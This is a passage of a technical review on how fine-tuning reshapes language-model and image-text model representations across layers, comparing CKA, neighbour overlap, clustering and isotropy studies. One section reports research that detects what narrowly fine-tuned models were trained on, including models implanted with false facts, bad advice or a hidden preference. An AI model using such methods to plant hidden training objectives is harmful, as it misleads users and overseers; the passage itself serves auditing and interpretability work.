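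Chopra's study lacks a control for the effect of the autoencoder's thresholds. Such a control would add random noise to the original model's activations until their raw cosine with the originals is 0.960, then run them through the same autoencoder. If the latent cosine falls to about 0.56, the thresholds explain the gap between the raw and latent cosines. If it falls only to 0.8, fine-tuning has moved the activations along directions that change the latents more than random ones do. Paraphrases with the same raw cosine would give a second reference point, and the cosine of the scores $s$ before the threshold would give a third. Chopra reports none of these, and gives results for only one seed. The finding that layer 22 changed more than layer 7 holds on both measures and for all four tasks. The latent cosine of 0.557 doesn't measure the share of the model's concepts that survived training.

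## Which layers leave the zero-shot baseline

In most comparisons, fine-tuning moves a model's later layers further from the zero-shot baseline than its earlier ones, as in Chopra's four runs. Where the change begins depends on the model, the task, the test texts and the similarity measure. Doimo and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence, having given the same questions to untouched, few-shot-prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same models.

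### One benchmark and three versions of each model

Doimo and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. They used MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, in which each question has four possible answers, A to D. They kept at most 200 questions per subject, for a total of 9,181. For each question, they recorded the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer.

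The models without fine-tuning answered with zero, one, two or five examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuned models answered with none. Fine-tuning used LoRA with rank 64, or 128 for the largest models. The training set combined MMLU's 285 development questions, five per subject, with validation questions. The two smaller Llama 2 models got up to 20 validation questions per subject, for a total of 1,065 training examples, and the others got up to 40, for a total of 1,439.

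Fine-tuning was meant to bring the models to about the accuracy of five-shot prompting. In Llama 3 8B, the fine-tuned and five-shot versions differed in accuracy by 0.3 points, so a large gap in task performance can't explain a difference in their geometry.

### Density-peak clustering and the Adjusted Rand Index

Nobody knows in advance how many clusters the activations form or what shape they have. Density-peak clustering avoids both assumptions by looking for regions where activations lie closer together than in their surroundings. It works in five steps:

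1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension $d$ of the activations at one layer. The version used here compares each activation's distance to its 32nd nearest neighbour with its distance to its 16th.
2. Estimate the density around each activation as $\rho_i = k/(N V_i)$. Here $k$ is 16, $N$ is the number of activations, and $V_i$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball that just reaches the 16th neighbour.
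3. Mark an activation as a peak if it has a higher density than its 16 nearest neighbours and isn't itself among the 16 nearest neighbours of a denser activation.
4. Put every other activation in the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
5. Find the densest point on the border between each pair of clusters. If a peak isn't significantly denser than that point, merge the two clusters, because the dip between them could be chance.

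To compare the clusters with the subjects or the answers, the researchers used the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI). It takes every pair of questions and checks whether the two groupings agree, either by putting both questions together or by keeping them apart:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{T - E}$$

$T$ is the number of pairs, $A$ is the number on which the groupings agree, and $E$ is the number expected to agree by chance. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Errors lower it sharply. If a method sorts three positive and three negative reviews into clusters of four and two, with one review in the wrong cluster, the clusters agree with the labels on 10 of 15 pairs. The agreement expected by chance is 7.6 pairs, so the ARI is only 0.32.

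### Few-shot prompting changes early layers and fine-tuning changes late ones

In Llama 3 8B, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning changed different halves of the network:

| Llama 3 8B | Zero-shot | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Number of clusters, first half | Below 40 | 60 to 70 | Below 40 |
| Best match with subjects, early layers (ARI) | Below 0.27 | 0.82 | Close to zero-shot |
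| Match with answers, late layers (ARI) | Close to 0 | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 14 | 16.5 | 21 |

With five examples, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 had more than 80% of their questions from a single subject. In all three versions, clusters from the same broad field, such as medicine or the humanities, tended to be close together. But the early layers of the fine-tuned model, much like those of the untouched model, contained some large clusters that mixed many subjects.

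The arrangement changes abruptly around layer 16 or 17 in all three versions, and the number of clusters drops to between 10 and 20. After that, the fine-tuned model differs most from the others. Between layers 20 and 30, four or five large clusters hold more than 70% of its questions, and over 90% of the questions in each of these clusters share an answer letter. With five examples in the prompt, one mixed cluster holds 70% of the questions in the last layers. If the shop's model behaved the same way, training would not change the broad grouping of reviews in the early layers, but would gather the late activations into a positive and a negative cluster.

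An ARI of 0.25 seems low for such uniform clusters. The likely reason is that the index compares the clusters with the correct answers, while the clusters follow the model's own answers, about a third of which are wrong. If the clusters matched the model's answers perfectly, the four letters were equally common and the errors were spread evenly, a model with accuracy $a$ would score

$$\text{ARI} = \left(\frac{4a - 1}{3}\right)^2$$

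This formula gives 0.28 for the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, close to the measured 0.25, and 0.22 for the fine-tuned Mistral, where the measured value is 0.2. The late clusters of the fine-tuned models therefore match their answers almost completely. By the same formula, the five-shot version could have reached 0.29, but it stayed below 0.05. Doimo and colleagues point out that a model can separate the answers correctly without forming distinct clusters, because activations can be on the right side of a boundary and still be close to it.

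Some of the subject clustering in the five-shot version could come from text that the prompts share. MMLU has only five development questions per subject. If the examples come from the question's own subject, as is usual for this benchmark, every five-shot prompt on anatomy contains the same five anatomy questions. This would be a simpler explanation than the one Doimo and colleagues give, that context helps the model recognise the subject earlier. Testing prompts with examples from other subjects would separate the two explanations.

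The effect of few-shot prompting on geometry also varies within the prompt. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of activations turns from one token to the next in Gemma 2 27B. More context straightened the path in ordinary text and in random walks on a grid, but in few-shot prompts it did so only in parts with an explicit structure, such as a repeated template.

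The intrinsic dimension row is the hardest in the table to interpret. The intrinsic dimension peaks near layer 16 in all three versions, which supports the idea of a transition there. But the rise from 14 to 21 isn't evidence of seven extra dimensions, for the reasons Schulte and Rügamer give.

The main pattern also appeared in a second set of about 6,700 questions, mostly on science and engineering, with only 50 training examples per topic. Few-shot prompting grouped the early activations by subject, with an ARI above 0.8. Fine-tuning again changed the layers after 17, although the match with the answers was weaker, at about 0.15.

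### What a neighbour overlap of 0.5 means

Doimo and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned and pretrained models directly, measuring their neighbour overlap at seven points during training. At the end of training, the overlap fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly alters the second half of the network.

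But an overlap of 0.5 at layer 13 means that half of each question's nearest neighbours had already changed before the sharp drop. The overlap fell by only another 0.2 over the next four layers. If "preserved" means that the same questions remain closest together, the layers just before the drop weren't preserved.

However, small moves can change many of a point's nearest neighbours without disturbing the larger arrangement. Where the density is even and the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the 32nd neighbour is $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the 16th. For Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning, $d$ is 14 near layer 16, so the 32nd neighbour is only 5% further away. Consistent with this, the number of early clusters and their match with the subjects stayed about the same.

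The choice of token may add to the effect. If every prompt ends with the same word, the last token starts with nearly the same activation for every question. In the early layers, these activations differ only by what the attention blocks have added so far. These differences are small, so slight changes can reorder the neighbours.

The neighbour overlap of 0.3 in the later layers is still far above chance, which would be about 0.01 even for 100 neighbours among 9,181 questions. In these layers, questions kept some of their old neighbours but gained a new coarse grouping by answer. In the early layers, the coarse grouping remained while many close neighbours changed. Comparing two fine-tuned runs with different random seeds would show how much of this early change is noise.

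### Why the two methods converge in Llama 3 70B

In Llama 3 70B, the late layers looked similar after few-shot prompting and after fine-tuning. Between layers 40 and 77, about 80% of the questions in the few-shot versions formed five large clusters, and in four of these more than 90% of the questions shared a letter. The few-shot clusters' match with the answers was 0.35 to 0.40, compared with about 0.45 after fine-tuning.

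Doimo and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence in its answers. The head scores each answer letter by comparing the final activation with a vector for that letter. As confidence rises, activations move away from the boundaries between letters, and clusters that had overlapped become separate. Training on labelled answers moves an 8-billion-parameter model towards this separation, which a larger and more accurate model can reach with a few examples in its prompt.

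Accuracy alone can't explain why the clusters in Llama 3 70B's late layers match the answers less closely without examples. The match fell from 0.3 with five examples to 0.05 with none, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.0%. The examples may also raise the probability the model gives to a single letter coming next, which would sharpen the clusters without adding much accuracy. Comparing the clusters with the probabilities the model gives each letter would test this.

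The convergence occurred only in the late layers. With five examples in the prompt, clusters in the early layers of Llama 3 70B matched the subjects with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.72. Fine-tuning did not reproduce this match.

### BERT and the exception for parsing

The idea that fine-tuning mostly changes the top layers dates from research on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned its 12-layer version on three tasks. These were MNLI (also called MultiNLI), the sentence-pair task in Chopra's study; SQuAD, finding the answer to a question within a passage; and dependency parsing, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

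The layer comparison used representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA. For 5,000 tokens, this method computes the cosine similarity between every pair of activations within each model, then correlates the base model's list of similarities with the fine-tuned model's. On Wikipedia sentences, the model fine-tuned on MNLI still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base model at the second-to-last layer. The model fine-tuned on SQuAD stayed close to the base model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The model fine-tuned on parsing began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

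Similarity scores don't show whether these changes were necessary, so Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers and trained only the rest. Accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same unless they also froze the last two layers. Performance on SQuAD dropped when three or fewer layers were trainable, and parsing needed more trainable layers than SQuAD to avoid a drop.

The parsing result is surprising because earlier research had found a lot of grammatical information in the base model. A task can therefore require deep changes even when the base model already holds much of the relevant information. Merchant and colleagues suggest that parsing does so because building a dependency tree takes several layers of processing.

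The training sets were far larger than the shop's, with over 400,000 sentence pairs for MNLI and 100,000 questions for SQuAD. Even so, Merchant and colleagues describe fine-tuning as "a conservative process". Small classifiers trained on the activations could still recover parts of speech, types of names and other linguistic properties, mostly losing less than three points. Zhou and Srikumar's later study, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), also found that training largely preserved the spatial arrangement of the data.

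Merchant and colleagues found that the amount of change also depends on the test text. The MNLI and SQuAD models' representations changed much more on held-out text from their own task than on Wikipedia, which resembles BERT's pretraining text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) shows the same effect in a newer model, Gemma 2 9B. Its base and instruction-tuned versions had similar activations throughout on web text, but diverged in the later layers on instructions. If the shop tested its model only on general text, it could miss most of the drift on kitchen reviews.

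### Random labels and the early layers

Goerttler and Obermayer found that the early layers of their small image network also changed less when they trained it from random starting weights. Little change in the early layers during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism that preserves what the network learned in pretraining, unless another training run provides a comparison.

They controlled the noise in the labels by adding a random whole number between 0 and $d$ to each true class number and wrapping around after the tenth class. With $d = 0$ the labels are correct, and with $d = 9$ they are completely random.

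Noisier labels led to less change in networks trained from random weights, especially in the early layers, because the last layer did most of the memorising. Pretrained networks instead changed more when the labels were noisier, including in the early layers. Goerttler and Obermayer suggest that a pretrained network unlearns structure that doesn't help with the new labels.

New labels change the early layers less if they are consistent. One test shifted all the class numbers, so that each class kept its images but had a new label. Another replaced the photographs with images of house numbers. Both changed these layers more than the original classes with correct labels did, but much less than random labels did.

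For the shop, this suggests that many wrongly labelled reviews could cause unusually large early drift. The evidence comes from a network with only four convolutional blocks and all its weights trainable, and it is not known whether a language model with a LoRA adapter would react the same way. The shop could test this by training one adapter on its real labels and another on the same labels shuffled among the reviews, then comparing the two layer by layer.

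### Layer-by-layer comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most newer studies of language models also find that the late layers change most, but many place the change closer to the end of the network than Doimo and colleagues do. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest OLMo 2 model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

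That fall is larger than it looks because the chance level is above zero. The researchers used 1,000 texts per dataset and give 4,096 numbers as a typical activation size. At those sizes, evenly spread Gaussian activations would score about 0.80 by chance. Rescaled so that this chance level becomes zero, the two scores would be about 0.9 and 0.7. Real activations have a lower chance level, so the true correction is smaller.

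In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models with up to 7 billion parameters, on tasks including sentiment classification, question answering and translation. In every case, the geometry of the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

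The location of the divergence also seems stable from run to run. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports the largest divergence at the third-to-last layer of its model. The layer-by-layer pattern had a correlation of 0.99 across three random seeds, and rewording the 150 test prompts gave the same correlation.

Differences in the measures may explain part of the disagreement about where the change begins. Neighbour overlap at the last token responds to small local changes at the position where the model forms its answer. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens before computing CKA. Averaging can dilute a change at the last token, and CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. The studies also trained their models differently, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each factor contributes. The shop should report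 the measure and the token along with the layer.

Which layers change also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compares models before and after training small parts of their weight matrices. On two tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, the activations stayed close to the base model's even in the last layer. When the task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews or judging whether sentences were grammatical, the upper layers drifted further the larger the trained part was. The shop's task is most like the film-review task.

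Some late drift may come from the form of the output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines OpenVLA, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Two versions were trained on the same tasks, but one produced movements as tokens and the other as continuous numbers. At layer 31, near the output, the cosine similarity of their average activations was 0.917 to 0.938. Versions with the same form of output but different training tasks had similarities of 0.973 to 0.992. The form of the output therefore changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did, though averages can hide differences between individual inputs. One could measure how much of the shop's late drift has the same cause by tuning a model only on the answer format.

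The layers most likely to change during fine-tuning may be identifiable before it starts. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA to find points where the representation changes abruptly between layers. Fine-tuning changed the layers at these points the most. This finding fits the transition in Llama 3 8B, which was already present before fine-tuning.

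Two studies conflict with the finding that early and middle layers stay stable. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) examines hyperfitting, which means training on a small set until the model fits it almost perfectly. The largest shift was at the end of the network, where the distance from the base model rose from 22.0 to 81.6. The paper describes the first 11 layers as largely intact because their cosine similarity stayed above 0.86. But at a cosine of 0.86, an activation has moved by at least 51% of its original length. Hyperfitting can therefore move early activations a long way, even if it moves late ones further.

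*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the lowest CKA in the middle layers after training large models on a sequence of tasks. This contradicts the usual pattern, but the training also differs from a single run on a small set. The middle layers might accumulate changes over several tasks that one task would not cause. Measuring CKA after every task would show when the middle layers begin to diverge.

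### Large changes and important layers

A layer can change a lot without contributing much to the gain in accuracy. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) finds that weight changes grew towards the top of the network. Across the fine-tuned models, however, changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better performance, at about 0.6.

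Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding LoRA to only some of the layers, while keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. In OLMo 2 7B, adapting the second fifth of the layers gave 37.5% on school maths problems, compared with 28% for adapting all of them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adapting only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The best result for each model is the highest of several combinations, so it probably overstates the gain from choosing the layers in advance. The poor result for the top fifth still shows that the layers that usually change most aren't always the best to train.

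Li and colleagues approached the question by estimating which connections inside a fine-tuned model its answers depend on. For sentiment, they took each text $x$ and made a corrupted copy $x'$ with the most emotional words masked. They then scored the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}(x) \cdot \Delta a_v\big]\right|$$

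Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the correct answer's score minus the best wrong answer's score. $\Delta a_v$ is the difference between $v$'s input for the original text and its input when $u$'s contribution comes from the corrupted copy. The gradient $\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}$ estimates how strongly that difference would affect $\mathcal{L}$. A high connection score means that the answer depends heavily on what $u$ sends to $v$.

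The components joined by the 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to keep at least 90% of the original performance. Because the score is an approximation, Li and colleagues also replaced the activations on these connections with those from the corrupted texts. This hurt performance much more than doing the same to 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most.

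The late changes may still be useful. The scores measure how much the fine-tuned model relies on a connection, which may have been just as important before fine-tuning. To measure the effect of the change itself, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B. On MMLU, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. The standard error of a score on the full test of 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points, so these differences are too small to show which block mattered.

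## What the change consists of

Two fine-tuned models can differ from their base models by the same amount but in different ways. In the shop's model, the activations for positive reviews may cluster and move away from those for negative ones. All activations, including those for recipes and news, may shift by the same amount in the same direction. Or the variation among activations may spread over more or fewer directions than before. These changes often occur together, but they affect new data differently, and each needs its own test.

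### Labels gather and move apart

Zhou and Srikumar studied five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers with 128 numbers per activation to 12 layers with 768. They fine-tuned each on five tasks, with 4,282 to 16,860 training examples per task. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, naming the grammatical relation between two words, predicting a preposition's semantic role, predicting its semantic function, and sorting questions into 50 types.

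The DirectProbe method groups activations into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and the regions the clusters span (their convex hulls) don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, examples with different labels are interleaved. To measure the distance between two clusters, the method fits the straight boundary with the widest gap between them and takes the width of that gap.

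In the smallest model, the part-of-speech examples formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, for 17 labels. The question examples went from 399 clusters to 51. To test whether the new arrangement was more useful, Zhou and Srikumar trained new two-layer classifiers on the frozen activations from before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy on question types rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. Accuracy on parts of speech rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%, so a much simpler arrangement does not always bring a large gain in accuracy.

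Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could separate the training labels in the 12-layer model on every task except question types. Fine-tuning still moved the labels apart. In the last layer, every label moved farther from its nearest neighbour, and the label averages moved in different directions, so this wasn't a uniform enlargement. Such movement can lower the loss even when every training example is already on the correct side, because wider gaps can still raise the probability of the correct label.

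What one task moves apart, another may push together. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the 12-layer model on three tasks in turn and measured each result on preposition function, which has 40 labels:

| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from nearest other label | Labels closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
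| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it moved together words that the preposition-role task has to tell apart. Larger distances between these words went with higher accuracy, but the test set has only 457 examples. Training on preposition role gained about four correct answers and training on part-of-speech tagging lost about 21, so only the loss is large enough to be convincing. In the shop's case, training on sentiment could move together reviews of kettles and toasters.

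Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the task being trained in one of the 25 combinations of model and task. In a four-layer BERT, accuracy on preposition function fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. Zhou and Srikumar found that this model also had the largest mismatch between training and test data. They measured the mismatch by correlating the distances between all pairs of labels in the training examples with the same distances in the test examples. The correlation fell from 0.82 before fine-tuning to 0.44 after. It also fell in every other case where they could compute it both before and after.

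They suggest that limiting this divergence may help ensure that fine-tuning improves accuracy, and say the idea needs further study. Their own results give it little support. The drop in accuracy is about five test examples, which could easily be chance. On the preposition role task, the correlation in the 12-layer model fell from 0.82 to 0.52, yet accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.1%. The divergence is better established, because it appeared across models and tasks. Because of it, distances between labels in the training data overstate or misplace the gaps between labels in new data.

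The shop should compare distances within and between labels on held-out reviews instead of counting clusters. If there are no more points than dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate them, whatever their labels. With 500 reviews and 1,152 numbers per activation, DirectProbe would find two clusters both before and after fine-tuning, even if someone shuffled the labels. Separability is a weak guide even with more data than dimensions. In the smallest BERT, the activations before fine-tuning separated all the training labels for preposition role, but a classifier trained on them reached only 58.4% on the test set.

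### A shift that all inputs share

In the lower layers of the 12-layer BERT, the label averages moved only a short way and nearly in parallel. Such movement can't separate labels, because it leaves the distances between them unchanged. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such a shift can appear even on inputs unrelated to the training data, and can reveal what that data was about.

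They examined 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that asserted a false fact, for example about how to bake cakes. Six had trained on bad advice, six on a game of hinting at a secret word, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. For each model, they ran 10,000 ordinary texts through the base and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

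$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position, and both activations come from the middle layer. Because the texts were unrelated to the training topic and to each other, averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what the differences have in common.

The researchers used a method called Patchscope to turn the vector $\bar\delta_j$ into words. They gave the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, replaced the last token's activation with a scaled version of $\bar\delta_j$, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the type of model.

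They also steered the models by adding the scaled vector $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations at every token as the model wrote, using the largest scale that still gave coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model wrote about "cozy cat coffee". Across the models, steered answers to unrelated questions resembled the fine-tuning data much more than unsteered answers did.

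A human who already knows the training topic can easily see signs of it in a list of tokens. To avoid this bias, Minder and colleagues gave the evidence to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the training objective without seeing the training data. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A description generally had to identify the broad topic to get a 2, and it had to include specific details to get a 4.

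| Evidence for the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscope tokens and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Patchscope tokens and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace was still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, even though that difference also included the changes from chat training. It appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and was slightly stronger with full fine-tuning. Chat training alone left no clear trace in three models, although the researchers had to substitute a public chat dataset for the real training data. Three image-text models trained on medical, food and satellite images had only weak traces. A strong shared shift therefore seems to depend on how similar the training examples are.

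Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time. They tested this by undoing the change along $\bar\delta$ and leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

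The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$. Replacing this part raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the change along $\bar\delta$ had been improving predictions there. On ordinary text, the replacement lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the change had been making predictions worse. In Gemma 3 1B, the replacement raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, about as much as replacements along comparison directions did.

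The experiment shows that a change useful on one topic spread to all the others, probably because every training text was about baking, so the loss never penalised the spread. It doesn't show overfitting in the usual sense of doing well on the training examples and worse on new examples from the same source, since a constant shift towards baking would probably also help with new documents about baking. The replacement also removes every change along $\bar\delta$, including changes that differ from text to text. Subtracting $\bar\delta$ itself would test the shared part alone.

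The results of mixing in ordinary text fit this explanation. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact was enough to weaken the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the level of the untrained model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In the models trained on bad advice, mixing in ordinary chat data weakened the trace without removing it, and the harmful behaviour remained.

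When Minder and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on two false facts, smaller training sets also weakened the trace, but the model again learned the facts less well. A faint trace may therefore only mean that the model learned little, which is another reason to compare models at similar accuracy.

This evidence comes from training sets much larger than the shop's. Forty thousand documents of about 500 tokens contain 20 million tokens, while the shop's 500 reviews of 40 tokens contain 20,000. But the shop's data are just as uniform, since they are all kitchen reviews in the same prompt format, so training could cause a shift towards kitchen appliances in every text the model reads. The shop can check for this shift by averaging the differences over recipes, news and other unrelated texts. The first token can be misleading here too. In Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope produced programming terms from that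 token even with the base model's activations, and these could be mistaken for a trace of training on code.

### The spread over directions changes

A representation is isotropic if its activations vary equally in all directions, which they rarely do. Some methods for correcting pretrained models improve accuracy by making activations more isotropic. In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) asked whether fine-tuning works the same way. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining data, to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, using the cosine similarity between the sentences' average activations as the score.

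Their measure of isotropy uses the principal directions $u$ of the activations $w_i$:

$$I = \frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)}, \qquad F(u) = \sum_i e^{\,u^\top w_i}$$

An isotropy value of 1 means a perfectly even spread. Fine-tuning raised BERT's isotropy from 0.000011 to 0.0041. That is a large relative increase, but the spread was still extremely uneven, so isotropy can't explain why performance rose from 54.1 to 84.4.

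Rajaee and Pilehvar then deleted some of the directions and measured performance again:

| Activations used | BERT, base | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, base | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Average subtracted | 59.7 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 81.3 |
| 12 strongest directions deleted | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| 700 weakest of 768 directions deleted | – | 82.9 | – | 78.6 |

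Deleting the directions with the most variation greatly improved measurements of sentence similarity in the base models but made them somewhat worse in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had therefore changed what these directions encode, from information that obscured sentence similarity to information that helps to measure it.

Rajaee and Pilehvar go further and conclude that the fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few top directions, but the table only partly supports this. Removing the 12 strongest directions from the fine-tuned BERT lowered its score by only about two points. Removing RoBERTa's 700 weakest directions lowered its score more than removing its 12 strongest. The useful information seems to be concentrated in a few dozen directions, with enough of it duplicated elsewhere that no small group of directions is essential.

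A harsher procedure caused a larger drop in BERT, from 84.4 to 64.4. It sorted the activations into 27 clusters, centred each one separately and deleted 12 directions from each. Centring the clusters alone lowered the fine-tuned model's score to 80.1 but raised the base model's to 67.7. Many of the base model's clusters reflected word frequency, and these faded during fine-tuning. Representations can therefore gather by label, as Zhou and Srikumar found, while older groupings fade.

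The paper also concludes that the number of stretched directions grew. After 12 directions were deleted, isotropy was 0.59 in the base BERT and 0.22 in the fine-tuned one, and 0.86 against 0.18 in RoBERTa. But this measure depends on the length of the activations as well as the shape of their spread. If the centred activations are roughly normally distributed along each direction, making them all $c$ times as long raises $I$ to the power $c^2$. Making BERT's activations 70% longer would therefore lower its score from 0.59 to 0.22 with no change in shape. RoBERTa's drop would require activations more than three times as long, so a real change in shape is more likely there. The entropy of the variance, which Schulte and Rügamer recommend, doesn't depend on length because it uses only each direction's share of the variance.

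### Low-rank change in image-text models

A change can also be confined to a few directions. This matters for data outside the training set, because a model might then adapt to its task and leave everything else as it was. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, build their method on this idea. They work with image-text models that other researchers' methods have adapted to some classes of image, using 16 examples per class and few trainable parameters. Their interest is in the remaining classes, which the model has to recognise without training. They write the change as

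$$g(x) = g^0(x) + U\,a(x)$$

where $g^0(x)$ is the pretrained model's vector for an image, $U$ is a matrix with only a few columns, and $a(x)$ states how far the image moves along each of them. The vectors for class descriptions change in the same way. According to the theory, training bends the directions that separate the trained classes from one another and hardly affects the directions between untrained classes.

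Tian and colleagues assume most of this. They stipulate that $a(x)$ is large for trained classes and small on average for untrained ones. They also assume that the differences between trained classes lie mostly in the space spanned by those classes' original text vectors. In support, they point out that methods with few trainable parameters often match full fine-tuning on trained classes. That makes a low-rank change plausible, but it isn't evidence about untrained classes. They further assume that images vary little along the direction between two easily confused untrained classes, which concerns only the pretrained model.

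Low-rank fine-tuning can still greatly change the representations of unrelated inputs. A rank-8 LoRA adapter restricts the change at its own layer to the same eight directions for every input, but its rank doesn't limit how far an input's representation moves along them. The shared shift that Minder and colleagues found is an extreme case, in which nearly every input moves along a single direction. Later layers can also spread the change over further directions.

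Tian and colleagues measured a consequence of the theory. They averaged all of a dataset's training images into one blurred image and wrote a caption that fits anything, such as "a photo of an object". If the model still scores one class above another for these neutral inputs, it has a bias that should predict which way its errors go. For the most lopsided confusions, where the model mistook one class for another much more often than the reverse, the prediction was right 79.7% of the time. Correcting for the bias raised average accuracy on untrained classes by about one point across 11 datasets. These results show that the bias exists and is useful to measure, but they would also be possible if fine-tuning had moved the untrained classes considerably and left the bias in place.

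The same paper's accuracy figures suggest that training does affect untrained classes. Average accuracy on these classes ranged from 63.2% to 77.5% across existing adaptation methods. The range would be much narrower if all of these methods had almost no effect on untrained classes.

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned both the image and text parts of six pretrained models and tested them throughout training on datasets with different classes from the training data. One of the tests was matching images to descriptions that didn't name the class. Performance on these datasets peaked before the checkpoint that was best on the training task in 65 of 72 cases. The more the weights moved after that peak, the more performance on held-out data tended to fall (correlation of 0.50 for matching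 descriptions and 0.73 for matching class names).

Onda and colleagues examined the geometry of the decline in a model trained on 200 bird species and tested on others. Images moved closer to the correct description but even closer to the wrong ones, so the margin between them shrank. Groupings among the images themselves largely survived, so the directions that separate untrained classes may persist in the image representations even as the match between images and text gets worse. This result comes from a single run, and a comparison run with the text part frozen didn't show the same pattern. The training was also more extensive than the light adaptation that Tian and colleagues studied, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that we can't assume fine-tuning leaves untrained classes unharmed.

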